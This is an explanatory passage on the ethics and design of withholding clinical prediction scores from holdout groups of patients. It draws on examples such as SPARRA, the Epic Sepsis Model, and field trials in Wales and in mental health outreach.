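Patients who had a score but received no treatment can't replace a holdout group, whose scores are withheld from doctors. Doctors chose not to treat those patients, often because their scores were low, so they are not typical. Withholding scores works less well if doctors learn how the score behaves and apply the same reasoning to patients without one. Assigning whole clinics to the holdout group would reduce this problem, because their doctors would not be working with the score.

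### The objection to withholding a score

In the example where the old score leaves a 2.4 percent risk, the 10,000 patients in the holdout group would have 300 complications without the score, compared with 240 with it. The other 90,000 patients would have 270 fewer complications. The health service prevents more harm overall, but about 60 people in the holdout group suffer a complication because it withheld a score it could have given them.

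Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues respond that the alternatives also harm people, since an inaccurate score affects the whole population. They argue that health services therefore have an ethical duty to consider a holdout. They accept that health services cannot use one where leaving even one patient without a score would be unacceptable.

Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) are more cautious in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, although two of them helped develop the method. They point out that a clinical trial normally requires real uncertainty about which treatment is better. A holdout usually lacks that justification, because the hospital would have no reason to use the score if it didn't help patients.

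Asking for consent would answer part of the objection, but volunteers may differ from other patients, and a model trained on them could be less accurate for everyone else. Choosing patients at random without consent gives better data, but those patients might reasonably expect their doctors to use every available tool. If the hospital withholds the model from whole clinics or regions, patients in the same place get the same care, but access to the model depends on where they live.

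Chislett and colleagues compare two real models. SPARRA estimates a person's risk of emergency hospital admission in Scotland over the next year. General practitioners see the scores monthly and consider many other factors when deciding on care, so a holdout, which withholds scores for some patients, would probably do little immediate harm and might be defensible. The Epic Sepsis Model updates its prediction every 15 minutes for patients already in hospital, who could die if treatment comes late. Chislett and colleagues consider a holdout there a "gross violation" of research ethics, with or without consent.

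Inaccurate predictions also do the most harm in cases like sepsis, so a holdout is easiest to justify where a contaminated model would do the least harm. For urgent alerts, a hospital may have to use other methods, such as estimating what would have happened without treatment, and accept more uncertainty about whether an update is safe.

### Trials in real use

The evidence for choosing a holdout's size comes from mathematics and simulation, but some trials have used similar comparison groups. Chislett and colleagues cite a trial in Wales in which general practices began using a score for emergency admissions at different, randomly chosen times, so researchers could measure the effect of introducing it. In principle, the practices still waiting could also have supplied data unaffected by the score for updating it.

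*Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025), a more recent example from outside hospital medicine, describes a field trial of a model that a mental health centre used to decide whom to contact. The researchers randomly made some people eligible for extra outreach and left the rest with the centre's usual outreach. Within the eligible group, they chose people at several levels of predicted risk, to find out who benefited most.

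Outcomes among the people who received only the usual outreach show how accurate the predictions are when nobody acts on them. The centre also couldn't have offered extra outreach to everyone, so random selection was easier to defend than withholding a score that takes almost no resources to calculate. Both trials were designed to measure how well a model worked or whom it helped. Neither compared a model retrained on the holdout group with one retrained on everyone, so they don't show how much a holdout would improve an update in practice.
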